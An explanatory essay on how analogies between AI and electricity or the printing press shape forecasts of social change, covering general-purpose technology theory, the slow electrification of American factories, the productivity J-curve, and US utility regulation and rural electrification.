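# Comparing transformative AI to electricity and to the printing press, and what each comparison implies for forecasting social change

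## What it means to compare AI to electricity or to the printing press

Forecasts of how artificial intelligence will change society often compare it with an older technology, usually electricity or the printing press. Writers who choose electricity tend to expect a broad rise in productivity that arrives late, because firms have to reorganise around the new technology before they benefit from it. Writers who choose printing tend to expect a long contest over knowledge and authority, whose outcome hardly anyone can foresee at the start. Both groups are trying to forecast how soon, in what order and how far a powerful new technology changes institutions, meaning lasting organisations or sets of rules such as churches, courts, schools, professions, regulators and firms.

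### How large a change

People who study the future of AI use the term "transformative AI" for AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed roughly that definition in 2016. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) found that other writers were using the word "transformative" for very different things. The consulting firm Deloitte, for example, applied it to changes already under way in finance in 2018.

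Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone required any change called "transformative" to be practically irreversible, meaning that no motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo it. Electricity easily meets this requirement, since trying to do without it now would very probably kill vast numbers of people by disrupting healthcare and trade. They then distinguished three levels of transformative change by breadth (how many parts of life change) and extremity (how large the change is for its period).

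| Level | What changes | Historical case |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life, with a pervasive rise in productivity | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | The basic measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

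The labels are easy to confuse because Karnofsky's "transformative AI" corresponds to *radically* transformative AI on this scale, one level above electricity. So a person who predicts that AI will be like electricity is predicting a smaller change than most forecasters mean by "transformative AI."

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone place electricity below the top of their scale because it did not, by itself, shift long-run measures of health, wealth and energy use as the industrial revolution did. They have no single invention to put at the top. Steam power is a candidate, but scholars disagree about how much it did alone, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions both seem to have come from clusters of technologies. AI may itself be such a cluster, since it includes language processing, computer vision and robotics. Printing is not on the scale, because the list of technological transformations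 behind it begins with coal and steam in 1770. Anyone who compares AI with printing therefore has to say how large a change printing made, which historians dispute.

The middle row of the table holds what economists call general-purpose technologies, which many sectors use, which keep improving, and which prompt further inventions in the sectors that use them. *General-Purpose Technologies* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1995) named these three properties pervasiveness, inherent potential for technical improvement, and "innovational complementarities". A later review, *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy* (Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, 2016), gives good examples of each. The laser is pervasive, since astronomers, shops and hospitals all use it. The electronic computer shows the potential for improvement, since the machine of 1945 was very different from that of 1950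 or 1960. Electricity shows the complementarities, because it helped make the computer possible, which in turn made the internet possible.

The economic theory of general purpose technologies is mostly about complementarities. A better motor or chip makes research more productive in the industries that use it, and their new products then prompt motor or chip makers to invent more. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, treat this feedback loop as what distinguishes general purpose technologies from other useful ones.

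A general-purpose technology does not necessarily cause upheaval. Lasers meet every criterion that Bekar and colleagues set for one, yet they fitted into the existing economy without forcing major restructuring. So even if AI is a general-purpose technology, a forecaster cannot tell from that alone whether any institution will have to change.

### Where the two comparisons came from

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, made the electricity comparison famous. He gave a talk on it at a Stanford forum on 25 January 2017, according to Synced's *Artificial Intelligence is the New Electricity* (2017). Lynch (2017), who reported the talk for Stanford's business school, quotes Ng as having "a hard time thinking of an industry" that AI would not transform "in the next several years". Ng was claiming that AI's effects would be both broad and fast. The obstacles he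 named were shortages of data and skilled people. Lynch's account does not mention electricity's roughly forty-year delay in factories, the part of its history that economists usually cite.

The idea slightly predates the talk. Kevin Kelly, a former editor of the magazine *Wired*, wrote in 2014: "Everything that we formerly electrified we will now cognitize." In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) traced the phrase "AI is the new electricity" and got about 37,000 results for an exact search in January 2020. They also complained that scholars of military affairs mentioned the comparison without examining it. Electricity has since become a favourite example for people who expect slow change, including those who hold the AI as Normal Technology thesis, which Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restate in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*.

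Printing entered the discussion earlier, through computer networks. *The Information Age and the Printing Press* (Dewar 1998), a paper for the American research institute RAND, compares media by how many people send and receive messages. The press was the first true one-to-many medium and networked computers were the first true many-to-many medium, and Dewar thought no change in communications between the two had been as dramatic as either. He reasoned that networks should have profound effects because the press's own profound effects came from its one-to-many character. He then looked for parallels in how people preserve, retrieve, own and acquire knowledge, on the principle that more parallels make a similar outcome more likely.

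Dewar called this "speculation of the highest order" and credited colleagues with parts of it. One of them, Carl Builder, had already argued that information technology could bring down the nation-state, much as printing had helped bring down the power of the Catholic Church. Dewar's argument is weakest in its history, which relies heavily on the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein's 1979 book, *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change*. He acknowledged that the book's claims about the Renaissance and the Scientific Revolution were controversial. If Eisenstein overstated the effects of the press, Dewar's forecast of the effects of networks should be scaled down too.

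Writers applied the printing press comparison to AI soon after the release of ChatGPT. Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher used it in February 2023, in The Wall Street Journal's *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution*, but spent much of the essay on how AI differs from printing. They wrote that printing produced an abundance of human thought, while generative AI distils it. Science after Gutenberg advanced in steps that other people could test, whereas a language model returns an answer without showing how it got there. Brookings' *Gutenberg's message to the AI era* (2024) was less guarded, calling AI the biggest thing since Gutenberg's press and drawing lessons for policy. The book historian Drimmer (2025), in *The Printing Press Democratized Knowledge*, objects that promoters of AI repeat the title phrase as a slogan and pass it off as history.

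Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) give the fullest scholarly version of the printing press comparison in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. They group large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, as ways for people to use information that others have accumulated. They consider the effects of such technologies "markedly different" from those of steam or electricity.

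### One class of technology, two channels of effect

Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar, who wrote one of the main books on general-purpose technologies, count both electricity and printing among them. Their later review gives two definitions that differ in one phrase. The narrow definition requires that the technology "has many uses" across most of the economy, and the broad one that it "is widely used" there. Electricity meets both. The movable-type press has one generic use that much of the economy needs, so it meets only the broad definition, which Bekar and colleagues prefer.

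In a review of *Economic Transformations*, the book by Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar, the economic historian Mokyr (2006) doubted that the printing press belongs in the same category as electricity. Mokyr wrote that electrical power and microprocessors are direct inputs into the production of many other goods, whereas the press "only reproduces information". Mokyr also asked why the pulley and the lever don't qualify if the engine and the wheel do. Bekar and colleagues reply that the category's boundary is a matter of degree, as with most categories in economics, and that a technology with close substitutes falls outside it.

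Whoever is right about the label, Mokyr's objection points to the difference that matters for forecasting, which is how each technology changed society. Electricity changed how people power machines and make things, so the firms that owned the machines had to decide what to rebuild. Printing changed how people copy claims and who controls the copying, which put pressure on institutions whose authority depended on that control, such as the Catholic Church during the Reformation. New institutions also developed around the press. Farrell and colleagues list editors, peer review and libel law, and stress that people had to work for them over a long time.

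The spread of the internet provides some evidence that the kind of benefit a technology brings affects who adopts it first. Agrawal and colleagues argue that general-purpose technologies have similar costs, because each adopter has to invent new processes to go with them, but different benefits. Steam provided a new source of power, the internet made communication cheaper, and AI makes prediction cheaper. The researchers then revisit a study of 86,879 American business establishments in 2000. Complicated internal systems, such as software for planning a company's resources, were more common in big cities, where expertise is easier to find. E-mail and web browsing were more common in less populated places, presumably because cheap contact with distant firms is worth more to a remote business. A forecaster who looked only at the cost of adoption would have expected cities to lead in both.

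AI seems to resemble both electricity and the printing press. A model that predicts which patients need a test is an input to production, much like a motor, while one that summarises what doctors have written about the test affects which claims people see and whom they trust. Even Farrell and Shalizi (2026), who are among the strongest supporters of the cultural comparison, use both. In *AI as Social Technology*, they compare AI to libraries and languages but also place it in what they call the Long Industrial Revolution.

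### Four dates, and four kinds of claim

"How soon" is ambiguous because a technology has at least four dates: when it is invented, when it is first put to real use, when it comes into wide use, and when institutions change because of it. Forecasters confuse these dates. Diffusion, the spread of a technology among its possible users over time, connects first use to wide use but does not by itself bring institutional change.

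Printing shows how far apart the dates can be. In Dewar's chronology, movable type of baked clay appeared in China in 1045, Gutenberg's press was operating in Mainz in 1450, and presses had spread throughout Europe by 1500. The important effects took more than a hundred years to become clear. A forecaster could therefore correctly say that printing took four centuries, fifty years, or more than a century, depending on the interval measured. Institutional change did not happen all at once either. In 1469, less than twenty years after Gutenberg's press was operating in Mainz, a Venetian printer obtained a legal privilege to print and sell a book for a fixed period. Most of the effects that interested Dewar were still far off.

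Scholars disagree about the starting date for electricity. Ding and Dafoe date the decisive cluster of inventions to the 1870s and 1880s, with the dynamo in 1871 and the steam turbine generator in 1884. Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar's book stressed a practical dynamo of 1867, and the economic historian Alexander Field replied that the steam turbine was the critical innovation. In their later review, Bekar and colleagues largely gave up on a single date, because a general-purpose technology is an evolving body of knowledge that no single machine contains. They note that the electronic computer clearly became a general-purpose technology between 1950 and 1990, but that nobody can say exactly when.

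The choice of starting date can affect a forecast more than anything else in it. If we apply Dewar's century to AI, the important effects become clear in the 2120s counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022, but in the 2040s counting from the electronic computers of the 1940s. The historian Ada Palmer would choose the earlier start. In an interview that Raven excerpts in *all iterations of the same one fundamental technological change*, she says that "we're having one Gutenberg revolution: the computer", and that generative AI is its latest stage after the personal computer, the internet, the mobile phone and social media.

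A comparison also needs a subject, which can be the size of a change, its speed, the order in which institutions change, or the kind of change. Ng's comparison was about size and speed. Dewar made claims about size (changes as dramatic as those of the late Middle Ages), speed (decades) and kind. The claim about kind was that unintended consequences would come to dominate the intended ones, as when Copernicus set out to correct an ancient work of astronomy and help with calendar reform, and ended up arguing that the Earth was not the centre of the universe.

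Claims about the order in which changes happen are rarer. Ding and Dafoe make one about armed forces, arguing that a military can expect to gain from a general-purpose technology only once it can draw on a strong civilian industry. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but it lacked the electrical industry to build on this, and its output of electricity per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

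Accepting one of these claims doesn't require accepting the others. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think an electricity-sized change from AI is plausible but doubt that it need take as long, because AI can spread through existing information technology. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher accept that AI's effects are comparable in size to printing's but argue that its effect on human understanding runs the other way. Dewar thought the parallels between networks and printing were strong enough to make profound cultural change a real possibility, but he thought it unwarranted to conclude that the age of networks would progress as the age of printing had.

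## How electricity changed factories, and why it took decades

When economists say that electricity took about forty years to raise productivity substantially, they mean in American factories. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a manufacturer probably first used it to drive machinery a year later, but manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s. Much of what economists know about the years in between comes from Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), which draws on engineers' lectures and trade journals of the time.

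### From one steam engine to one motor per machine

In a typical factory of the early 1880s, a single steam engine or water wheel powered all the machines. It turned iron or steel shafts, usually three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts connected these line shafts to shorter countershafts, and more belts ran from the countershafts down to the machines. Since every belt had to reach a shaft, manufacturers arranged their machines in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. The whole network turned from morning to night even if only a few machines were working, and one broken shaft could stop a room. Belts between floors ran through holes in the ceiling, which could also let fire spread. Engineers estimated that turning the shafts took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power.

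The owners of the first factories to use electric motors put a large motor where the steam engine had been and belted it to the same line shafts. In a textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now draw power from a dam some distance upriver, but nothing changed on the factory floor. Manufacturers at this stage thought of electricity as a convenient way to get power to the building.

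The next arrangement was group drive, in which each cluster of related machines had its own motor and short line shaft. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, were probably the first to do this on a large scale, with 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting across perhaps 40 shops. A manager could now shut down one shop and leave the others running. Shafts could also point in any direction, which let the Keating Wheel Company build a factory in 1897 with six wings at right angles to the main building. That plan would have been very awkward with one central engine.

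Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of a finished product, so this saving lowered total cost by less than 1%. Some buyers already cared more about other benefits. In 1893 two suppliers offered to turn the line shafts of a new textile mill in Columbia, South Carolina, with large motors. General Electric instead proposed seventeen smaller motors, each driving a group of machines, which would reduce dirt and the risk of fire, and it won the contract even though its bid was the most expensive.

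Unit drive gave every machine its own motor. In the 1890s most engineers advised against it for all but the largest machines because it required more motor capacity. The machines in a group rarely all need full power at once, so a shared motor can be fairly small, whereas a separate motor has to be big enough for its machine's heaviest load. Together, the motors for unit drive often had five to seven times the capacity of the single motor that could have driven the same group.

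With a motor on each machine, manufacturers could put machines anywhere, including in the order of the work. They could also move heavy pieces with overhead cranes, since there was no shafting in the way. Operators had better light and steadier speeds, and a fault stopped only one machine. David and Wright (2003) explain in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* that walls no longer had to support the shafting, so firms could build lighter, single-storey factories through which materials flowed faster and more reliably.

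Devine quotes F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, who in 1901 summarized what manufacturers had reported after switching to electric drive. Output often rose by 20 or 30%, or more, with the same floor space, machines and workers. These firms had chosen to convert and to tell other engineers about it, so an average factory probably gained less. Still, even a 5% increase in output would have been worth several times the saving on coal. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power as shafts and belts.

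### The surge of the 1920s

The economic historian Paul David made this history famous among economists. He was responding to Robert Solow's 1987 remark that "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), David answered that someone in 1900 could have said the same about electricity. He reported that in 1899 only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach 50%.

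The figures for manufacturing that Devine assembled show how the spread of motors compares with productivity.

| Year | Electric motors' share of power for machinery | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Electric motors' share of factory power rose along a roughly S-shaped (logistic) curve, which researchers often fit to adoption, but productivity did not follow the same path. Between 1909 and 1919, the share more than doubled, while output per hour rose only 12%. Between 1919 and 1929, the share grew by about half and output per hour rose 72%. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling for forty years, also began to rise in that decade.

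Devine's explanation is that the early motors mostly went into group drive, and that unit drive became most common only in the late 1910s and the 1920s. This fits the figures well, but it depends mostly on the shift to unit drive, and nobody at the time counted how many factories used each system. Devine had to infer the dates from other evidence: engineers were still arguing over the two systems in 1926, toolmakers were slow to redesign their machines, and cheap power from utilities came late.

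David and Wright measured the surge with total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. In American manufacturing it had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades. From 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year. Its total growth over that decade was 76%, compared with 22% for the private domestic economy as a whole and 14% for farming.

David and Wright also checked whether a few industries could account for the surge. The economist Arnold Harberger had distinguished yeast-like growth, which raises all industries evenly, from mushroom-like growth, which pops up in unpredictable places. David and Wright found the yeast-like pattern. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, and the one exception, transportation equipment, had done extremely well in the decade before. Capital per unit of output fell in 15 of 17 groups, and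 the industries that electrified more tended to see larger improvements. Such a broad change is hard to explain without a cause that affected nearly all of manufacturing.

Electricity was one of several causes. Before 1914, more than a million European immigrants arrived in the United States each year. The war interrupted this, and Congress then passed laws that sharply restricted immigration. After 1920, the hourly wage of industrial workers, relative to prices in general, was 50 to 70% higher than ten years earlier. Employers hired more selectively, and workers changed jobs less often. In the same years, other manufacturers were copying Henry Ford's assembly line, whose engineering Ford had deliberately made public.

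David and Wright think these developments reinforced one another. An electrified plant with a fast flow of materials is easy to disrupt, for example, so its owner has more reason to pay for experienced and reliable workers. If they are right, we can't credit electricity with the whole 5% a year, and a country that electrified without the rise in wages would probably have had a smaller surge.

The surge also looks less dramatic over a longer period. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) gives a long-run estimate, made by David and Moses Abramovitz, that adjusts for the changing quality of labour and capital. On this measure, American total factor productivity grew at close to 1.4% a year throughout the years 1890 to 1966, and only slightly faster after 1929 than before. The electrification of factories is therefore hard to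 see in averages over several decades.

### Why factories waited

David and Wright attribute most of the delay before the 1920s to old plant and equipment that still worked. A mill with a good steam engine and sound shafting could stay profitable for decades, and scrapping it to gain a better layout usually did not pay, so owners often added motors to what they had. Devine reports that utilities had trouble selling power to firms that already owned generators and had much more success with firms putting up new buildings. At least one shoe factory in Maine was still turning its line shafts with an electric motor in 1962.

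New buildings mattered because the largest gains came from changing the factory's layout. Putting motors in an existing multi-storey mill saved some coal, but an owner who built on an empty site could arrange the whole factory around the work. Economists call such spending complementary investment, meaning the buildings, skills, software or reorganisation that a new technology needs before it pays off. Industries that were growing fast had to build anyway, and David found that they electrified first. Most other industries had to wait until the 1920s for a good time to invest.

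The machines also had to change. In 1901 toolmakers did not generally build machines that an owner could connect directly to a motor. By 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30% of their models for this. One engineer argued that year that there would be no permanent advance until toolmakers designed the machine and the motor for each other, but a 1928 textbook still described this practice as only a trend.

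Even owners with the money and land for a new factory needed someone who knew how to design an electric one, and David stresses how few architects and engineers did. Some utilities tried to help. Detroit Edison had found that its customers needed a working system as well as electricity, so in 1905 it offered to lend manufacturers motors and to do the engineering and installation for free.

The price of power also slowed electrification. In 1909 factories generated the electricity for 64% of their own motor capacity, so many firms converting to electric drive also had to build and run a small power station. Alternating current allowed utilities to send power over long distances, and the steam turbine made very large stations cheaper to run than small ones. By 1919 utilities supplied 57% of factories' motor capacity. David and Wright date the real momentum of electrification to 1914–1917, when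 utilities' inflation-adjusted rates fell substantially.

Many owners who kept their shafts were making the right decision, given the price of power in 1900 and the machine tools then on sale. The engineer who reviewed the two systems for General Electric in 1926 still thought it difficult to say which was better without knowing all the details of a plant.

Knowing which cause mattered most would help forecasters. If it was old equipment, they could estimate a delay from how long equipment lasts and how fast an industry is growing. A delay caused by a shortage of know-how would be harder to estimate, because it depends on how quickly people learn and how easily they can pass on what they have learned. It isn't possible to tell from the American record which cause mattered most, because the obstacles eased at about the same time. Within roughly ten years, power became cheap, labour became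 expensive, better machines came on sale and firms began building again.

### The productivity J-curve

Some of the delay may also lie in how statisticians measure productivity. Suppose a manufacturer pays engineers to spend a year designing a new factory layout. The firm will use the plan for years, but the national accounts record only the engineers' wages and don't count the plan as output, so productivity seems to fall. Later, when the plan helps the firm produce more, the accounts include the extra output but don't count the plan as an input, so productivity seems to rise faster than it does.

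Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson worked this out formally in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). The name refers to the shape of the graph, since measured productivity dips and later climbs. Economists now look for the same dip in data on AI. In simplified notation, the result is

$$g_{\text{measured}} \approx g_{\text{true}} + s_U\,g_U - s_I\,g_I$$

Here $g_{\text{measured}}$ and $g_{\text{true}}$ are the measured and actual growth rates of total factor productivity. The last term represents investment left out of the statistics, where $s_I$ is its share of measured output and $g_I$ is its growth rate. The middle term represents the stock of uncounted assets that this investment builds up, such as plans, training and new routines. The stock grows at rate $g_U$, and $s_U$ is the value of what it contributes each year as a share of measured output.

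Suppose that true productivity grows by 1% a year throughout. Early on, uncounted investment equals 4% of output, the uncounted assets contribute 2% of output, and both are growing by 25% a year. Growth in the assets adds 0.5 percentage points to measured productivity growth and growth in the investment subtracts 1.0, so measured growth is 0.5%. Many years later, firms have stopped increasing their uncounted investment, so it no longer lowers measured growth. The assets now contribute 8% of output and are still growing by 5% a year, which adds 0.4 points and brings measured growth to 1.4%. An economist looking only at the statistics would see a slump followed by a boom, although true growth never changed.

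The J-curve therefore describes a different kind of delay from the one in Devine's history. A factory with group drive really was producing little more than before, and better accounting would not have changed that. David thought that a new general-purpose technology causes real delay and mismeasurement at once, because firms spend resources on failed experiments and retraining while existing statistics cover new products badly. The difference matters because people already have the benefits if they are only mismeasured, but will have to wait for them if they are really delayed.

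Most of the delay in American factories must have been real. If true productivity had been growing by 5% a year and the statistics had missed four points of that, the formula would require uncounted investment equal to 16% of output and growing by 25% a year, even before allowing for the assets it built up. At that rate, uncounted investment would be as large as measured output in about ten years, but the slow period lasted about thirty. Uncounted investment could therefore have hidden a few tenths of a point of growth a year, but not four points a year for three decades.

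### Did it happen anywhere else?

One country's factories are weak evidence for a general rule. In *General Purpose Technologies*, Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) looked for a second case by comparing electricity with computers in the United States. To date the two eras consistently, they started each in the year the technology reached a 1% share in the median industry. This was 1894 for electricity, measured by its share of factory horsepower, and 1971 for information technology, measured by its share of the capital stock.

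The two eras had much in common. Productivity at first grew more slowly than in the decades just before, and for electricity, growth picked up only after 1915. Inventors obtained more patents, and more firms joined and left the stock market. Jovanovic and Rousseau concluded that David had been right to treat electricity and computers as instances of the same thing.

Jovanovic and Rousseau also found large differences between the spread of electricity and the spread of computers. The price of computing fell at least 100 times faster than the price of electricity had, yet computers spread more slowly and less evenly. Manufacturing industries had electrified at about the same time. By contrast, six of the 62 sectors studied for the computer era already had more than 5% of their capital in information technology by 1975, while some did not invest seriously until after 1985. One explanation they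 suggest is that it makes sense to delay buying when a price is falling fast, in which case rapid improvement in a technology can slow its adoption.

The comparison has problems as evidence for a common pattern. Jovanovic and Rousseau report that American productivity growth had been declining for more than ten years before 1971, so the arrival of the microprocessor can't have started the decline. The two starting dates also use different measures, a 1% share of horsepower for electricity and a 1% share of all capital for computers, which may not be equivalent.

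Looking at other countries that electrified is a more demanding test. In *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, Ristuccia and Solomou (2014) studied the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan. They set aside the question of an early slowdown, on which theorists disagreed, and tested only whether electrification eventually brought a lasting rise in manufacturing labour productivity. They regarded this rise, which they called a productivity bonus, as the one prediction all the theories shared.

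Earlier work had mostly measured electrification by the share of factory power that came from electric motors. Ristuccia and Solomou instead measured how much electricity factories used per worker, partly because a motor running two shifts does more work than one running a single shift. They found that American factories used about three times as much electricity per worker as European ones for much of the period. In the early 1920s the other four countries were roughly where the United States had been in 1907, and by the mid-1930s they had reached the American level of 1920. Price probably explains a good part of the gap, since British manufacturers in 1935 paid about 50% more for a unit of electricity than American ones.

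Ristuccia and Solomou compared these figures with productivity and found no general bonus from electrification. The strong relationship that others had seen in the United States did not readily extend to the other countries. Within Britain, they used the 1930 and 1935 censuses of production, which covered 108 manufacturing industries, and found that the correlation between electrification and labour productivity was moderate at best and in many respects weak. They concluded that economists had paid too much attention to how widely a technology spreads, and too little to how quickly it spreads and how much each user gains.

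These results seriously weaken the idea that every country repeats the American sequence, but they do less to weaken Devine's account of how factories changed. The American surge began at about the level of electricity use that the other four countries reached only in the mid-1930s. If a surge requires that level, theirs could not have begun earlier, and the study ends before the Second World War, leaving only a few years in which to see one. The British comparison covers only five years during a depression, when few firms were likely to be building new factories. However, if defenders of the idea can always say that the surge is still to come, the idea makes no testable prediction.

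In the final version of their review, published in 2018, Bekar and colleagues argued instead that Ristuccia and Solomou had tested a claim the theory does not make. In their view, technical characteristics alone make something a general-purpose technology, whatever its effect on national productivity. The early mathematical models did predict a slowdown followed by a surge, but only because their designers had set out to produce that pattern. The models assumed, for example, that an economy uses just one general-purpose technology at a time and that everyone can tell at the start what it will eventually be worth.

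Two of the reviewers, Carlaw and Lipsey, had built a model in 2011 without these assumptions. In its simulations, several general-purpose technologies overlap, each at a different stage, and nobody can foresee how any of them will turn out. The arrival of a new one has no consistent effect on productivity growth, and the technologies' effects usually cancel out in the national figures. The effect of an unusually powerful technology can still be visible there, and Bekar and colleagues think electricity's probably was. They add that neither railways nor the iron steamship clearly brought a slowdown followed by a surge.

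They still claim that a new general-purpose technology keeps growth from slowing. As firms accumulate more equipment of a familiar kind, each addition yields less, but a technology with many uses creates new opportunities to invest. Productivity is then higher than it would have been otherwise, even if its growth rate never jumps.

This is a reasonable defence of the concept, but it makes the concept much less useful for forecasting. National productivity figures cannot directly confirm that productivity is "higher than it would have been", because no one can observe the same economy without the technology. And if a general-purpose technology may or may not bring a slowdown or a surge, classifying AI as one does not help forecasters predict when its benefits will show up in the statistics.

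The number of cases is also small. Alexander Field compared eleven published lists of general-purpose technologies and found that only steam, electricity and information technology appeared on all of them. Ristuccia and Solomou would drop steam, which they estimate took more than 150 years to come into general use, far too gradually to cause any sudden change in growth. That leaves two cases, and the clearest evidence for a delayed surge in both comes from the United States.

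## How electricity changed homes, regulation and public institutions

American factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity, but its other effects took different amounts of time. The table lists years since 1882, when the first American central station (a plant that sells power to many customers over a network of wires) began operating.

| Change in the United States | Date | Years after 1882 |
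|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin and New York put power companies under state commissions | 1907 | 25 |
| Factory productivity surges | 1920s | about 40 |
| 85% of non-farm homes have electricity | 1930 | 48 |
| Congress regulates interstate power sales and holding companies | 1935 | 53 |
| More than 80% of farms have electricity | 1950 | 68 |

### Why states regulated power companies

Early power companies dealt mainly with city governments, which controlled the streets where the wires had to go. According to Troesken's *The Institutional Antecedents of State Utility Regulation* (1994), Massachusetts was the only state that regulated utilities other than railroads in the nineteenth century, and even its powers were limited.

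The traditional argument for regulation starts from the high fixed costs of a network. If the plant and wires cost $F$ a year, each extra unit of power costs $c$ to produce, and the company sells $Q$ units, then

$$\text{average cost} = \frac{F}{Q} + c$$

Suppose $F$ is $90,000, $c$ is 3 cents, and the company sells 3 million units a year. Its average cost is 6 cents. If a rival puts up a second set of wires and takes half the customers, the average cost of both companies rises to 9 cents. Each can still gain by undercutting the other as long as the price stays above 3 cents, so prices may fall until one company fails or the two merge. The survivor then has no competitor to limit its prices. Economists call this a natural monopoly, and a common remedy is to give one company the exclusive right to serve an area while a public commission limits its prices.

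Troesken gives two other explanations. Companies may have lobbied for state commissions to escape stricter regulation by cities, or commissions may have protected investments that nobody could move or resell. Once a company had laid its wires, a city could force its prices down, and customers who had already bought lamps were exposed to price increases by the company.

Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's main electric company, seems to have had both motives. In an 1898 speech to the industry, he offered to accept price limits based on cost in return for exclusive franchises. According to *Samuel Insull's Argument for State Regulation of Monopoly Electric Utilities*, on the economics blog Knowledge Problem, Insull expected this protection to let utilities borrow more cheaply, and he preferred state regulation to local politics. Most other heads of electric companies opposed him at first.

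Troesken's evidence comes from Chicago's gas industry. In the late 1870s, a new way of making gas made plants much cheaper. Six new companies formed between 1881 and 1885, and within a decade gas prices had fallen by about half after inflation. The companies then lobbied for laws to restrict entry and allow mergers, which Illinois passed in 1897, and no new competitor appeared after that. The city gained the power to set gas prices in 1905, and a state commission took over in 1913. Troesken thinks the companies sought state regulation because the city was less friendly to them. If electric companies reasoned the same way, the timing of regulation depended partly on their lobbying and not only on fixed costs.

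Wisconsin could act quickly because it already had a railroad commission, set up in 1905, and in 1907 it extended the commission's powers to other utilities. New York created its own commissions that year, and other states used the two states as models, according to *Commission Regulation of Public Utilities*, an early survey of the laws. Nearly thirty states created commissions between 1907 and 1922.

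State commissions had little control over power sold across state lines or over holding companies that owned utilities in many states. Congress dealt with both in the Public Utility Act of 1935.

### Why farms waited, and what the government did

Engineers could send power a hundred miles by 1915, and most American farmers lived within that distance of a generating station. The obstacle was cost. *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification* (Lewis and Severnini, 2017) quotes a 1925 estimate that a mile of line could serve 50 to 200 customers in a city but only three in the country. Farmers who wanted power usually had to pay $2,000 to $3,000 a mile for the line, and then higher rates than people in town.

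Companies also underestimated how much electricity farmers would use. In a trial at Red Wing, Minnesota, from 1923 to 1928, a handful of farms used 50% more than the organisers had predicted. By the 1930s, many utilities had also merged into large holding companies, so they no longer had to hurry to claim territory before rivals did.

President Franklin Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration in May 1935, when 10.9% of farms had power from a central station. According to the agency's history, *Rural Lines—USA*, a committee of private utilities told it there were "very few farms requiring electricity for major farm operations that are not served". According to Asterisk's *How Co-ops Electrified America*, the agency's first head, Morris Cooke, had preferred to work through private companies, but the few that applied for loans proposed rates he thought far too high.

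Congress then passed the Rural Electrification Act of 1936, which gave preference to public bodies and nonprofit groups. They could borrow for up to 25 years at roughly the government's own interest rate, and the loans could also pay for wiring homes and buying appliances. Farmers formed cooperatives, which usually charged a $5 membership fee. Many states had no law under which electric cooperatives could organise, so the agency drafted one, and 23 states had passed such laws by 1940. Its engineers also standardised the lines and spaced the poles farther apart. This brought the average cost below $825 a mile, as Econ Focus' *Electrifying Rural America* (2020) reports, and about half of all farms had power by the end of the Second World War.

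How much the government did to bring electricity to farms is open to dispute. The historian Hirsh argues in *Powering American Farms* (2022) that the standard story is unfair to private companies. They quadrupled the number of farms with electricity between 1923 and 1933, and until 1950 they connected more farms than the federal agency did. In a 2023 review of the book, Cater agrees that private companies did not wholly ignore farmers but thinks Hirsh often takes the companies' promoters at their word. The number of connections also doesn't settle the matter, because some companies may have built lines after 1935 to keep cooperatives out of their territory.

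Lewis and Severnini tried to measure what electricity did for the places that got it. A simple comparison would mislead, since companies tended to connect promising places first. So the two economists used the distance from each of 2,162 rural counties to the nearest large power plant, as more than 600 such plants opened between 1930 and 1960. Rural customers used less than a tenth of a typical plant's output, so companies are unlikely to have chosen the sites with farmers in mind. In simplified form, the equation is

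$$Y_{ct} = \beta D_{ct} + \eta_c + \lambda_{st} + \text{controls} + \varepsilon_{ct}$$

$Y_{ct}$ is an outcome, such as the value of farmland, in county $c$ and year $t$, and $D_{ct}$ is nearness to a plant in tens of miles. The term $\eta_c$ removes lasting differences between counties, $\lambda_{st}$ removes anything that affected a whole state in a given year, and $\varepsilon_{ct}$ is the unexplained variation. The coefficient $\beta$ is then the effect of having a plant ten miles closer.

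In the short run, electricity raised property values, farm employment and the farm population, but had little effect on local incomes or overall employment. Lewis and Severnini calculate that a typical farm would have given up 24% of its annual income for electricity, and that about 60% of the benefit came from better living conditions at home.

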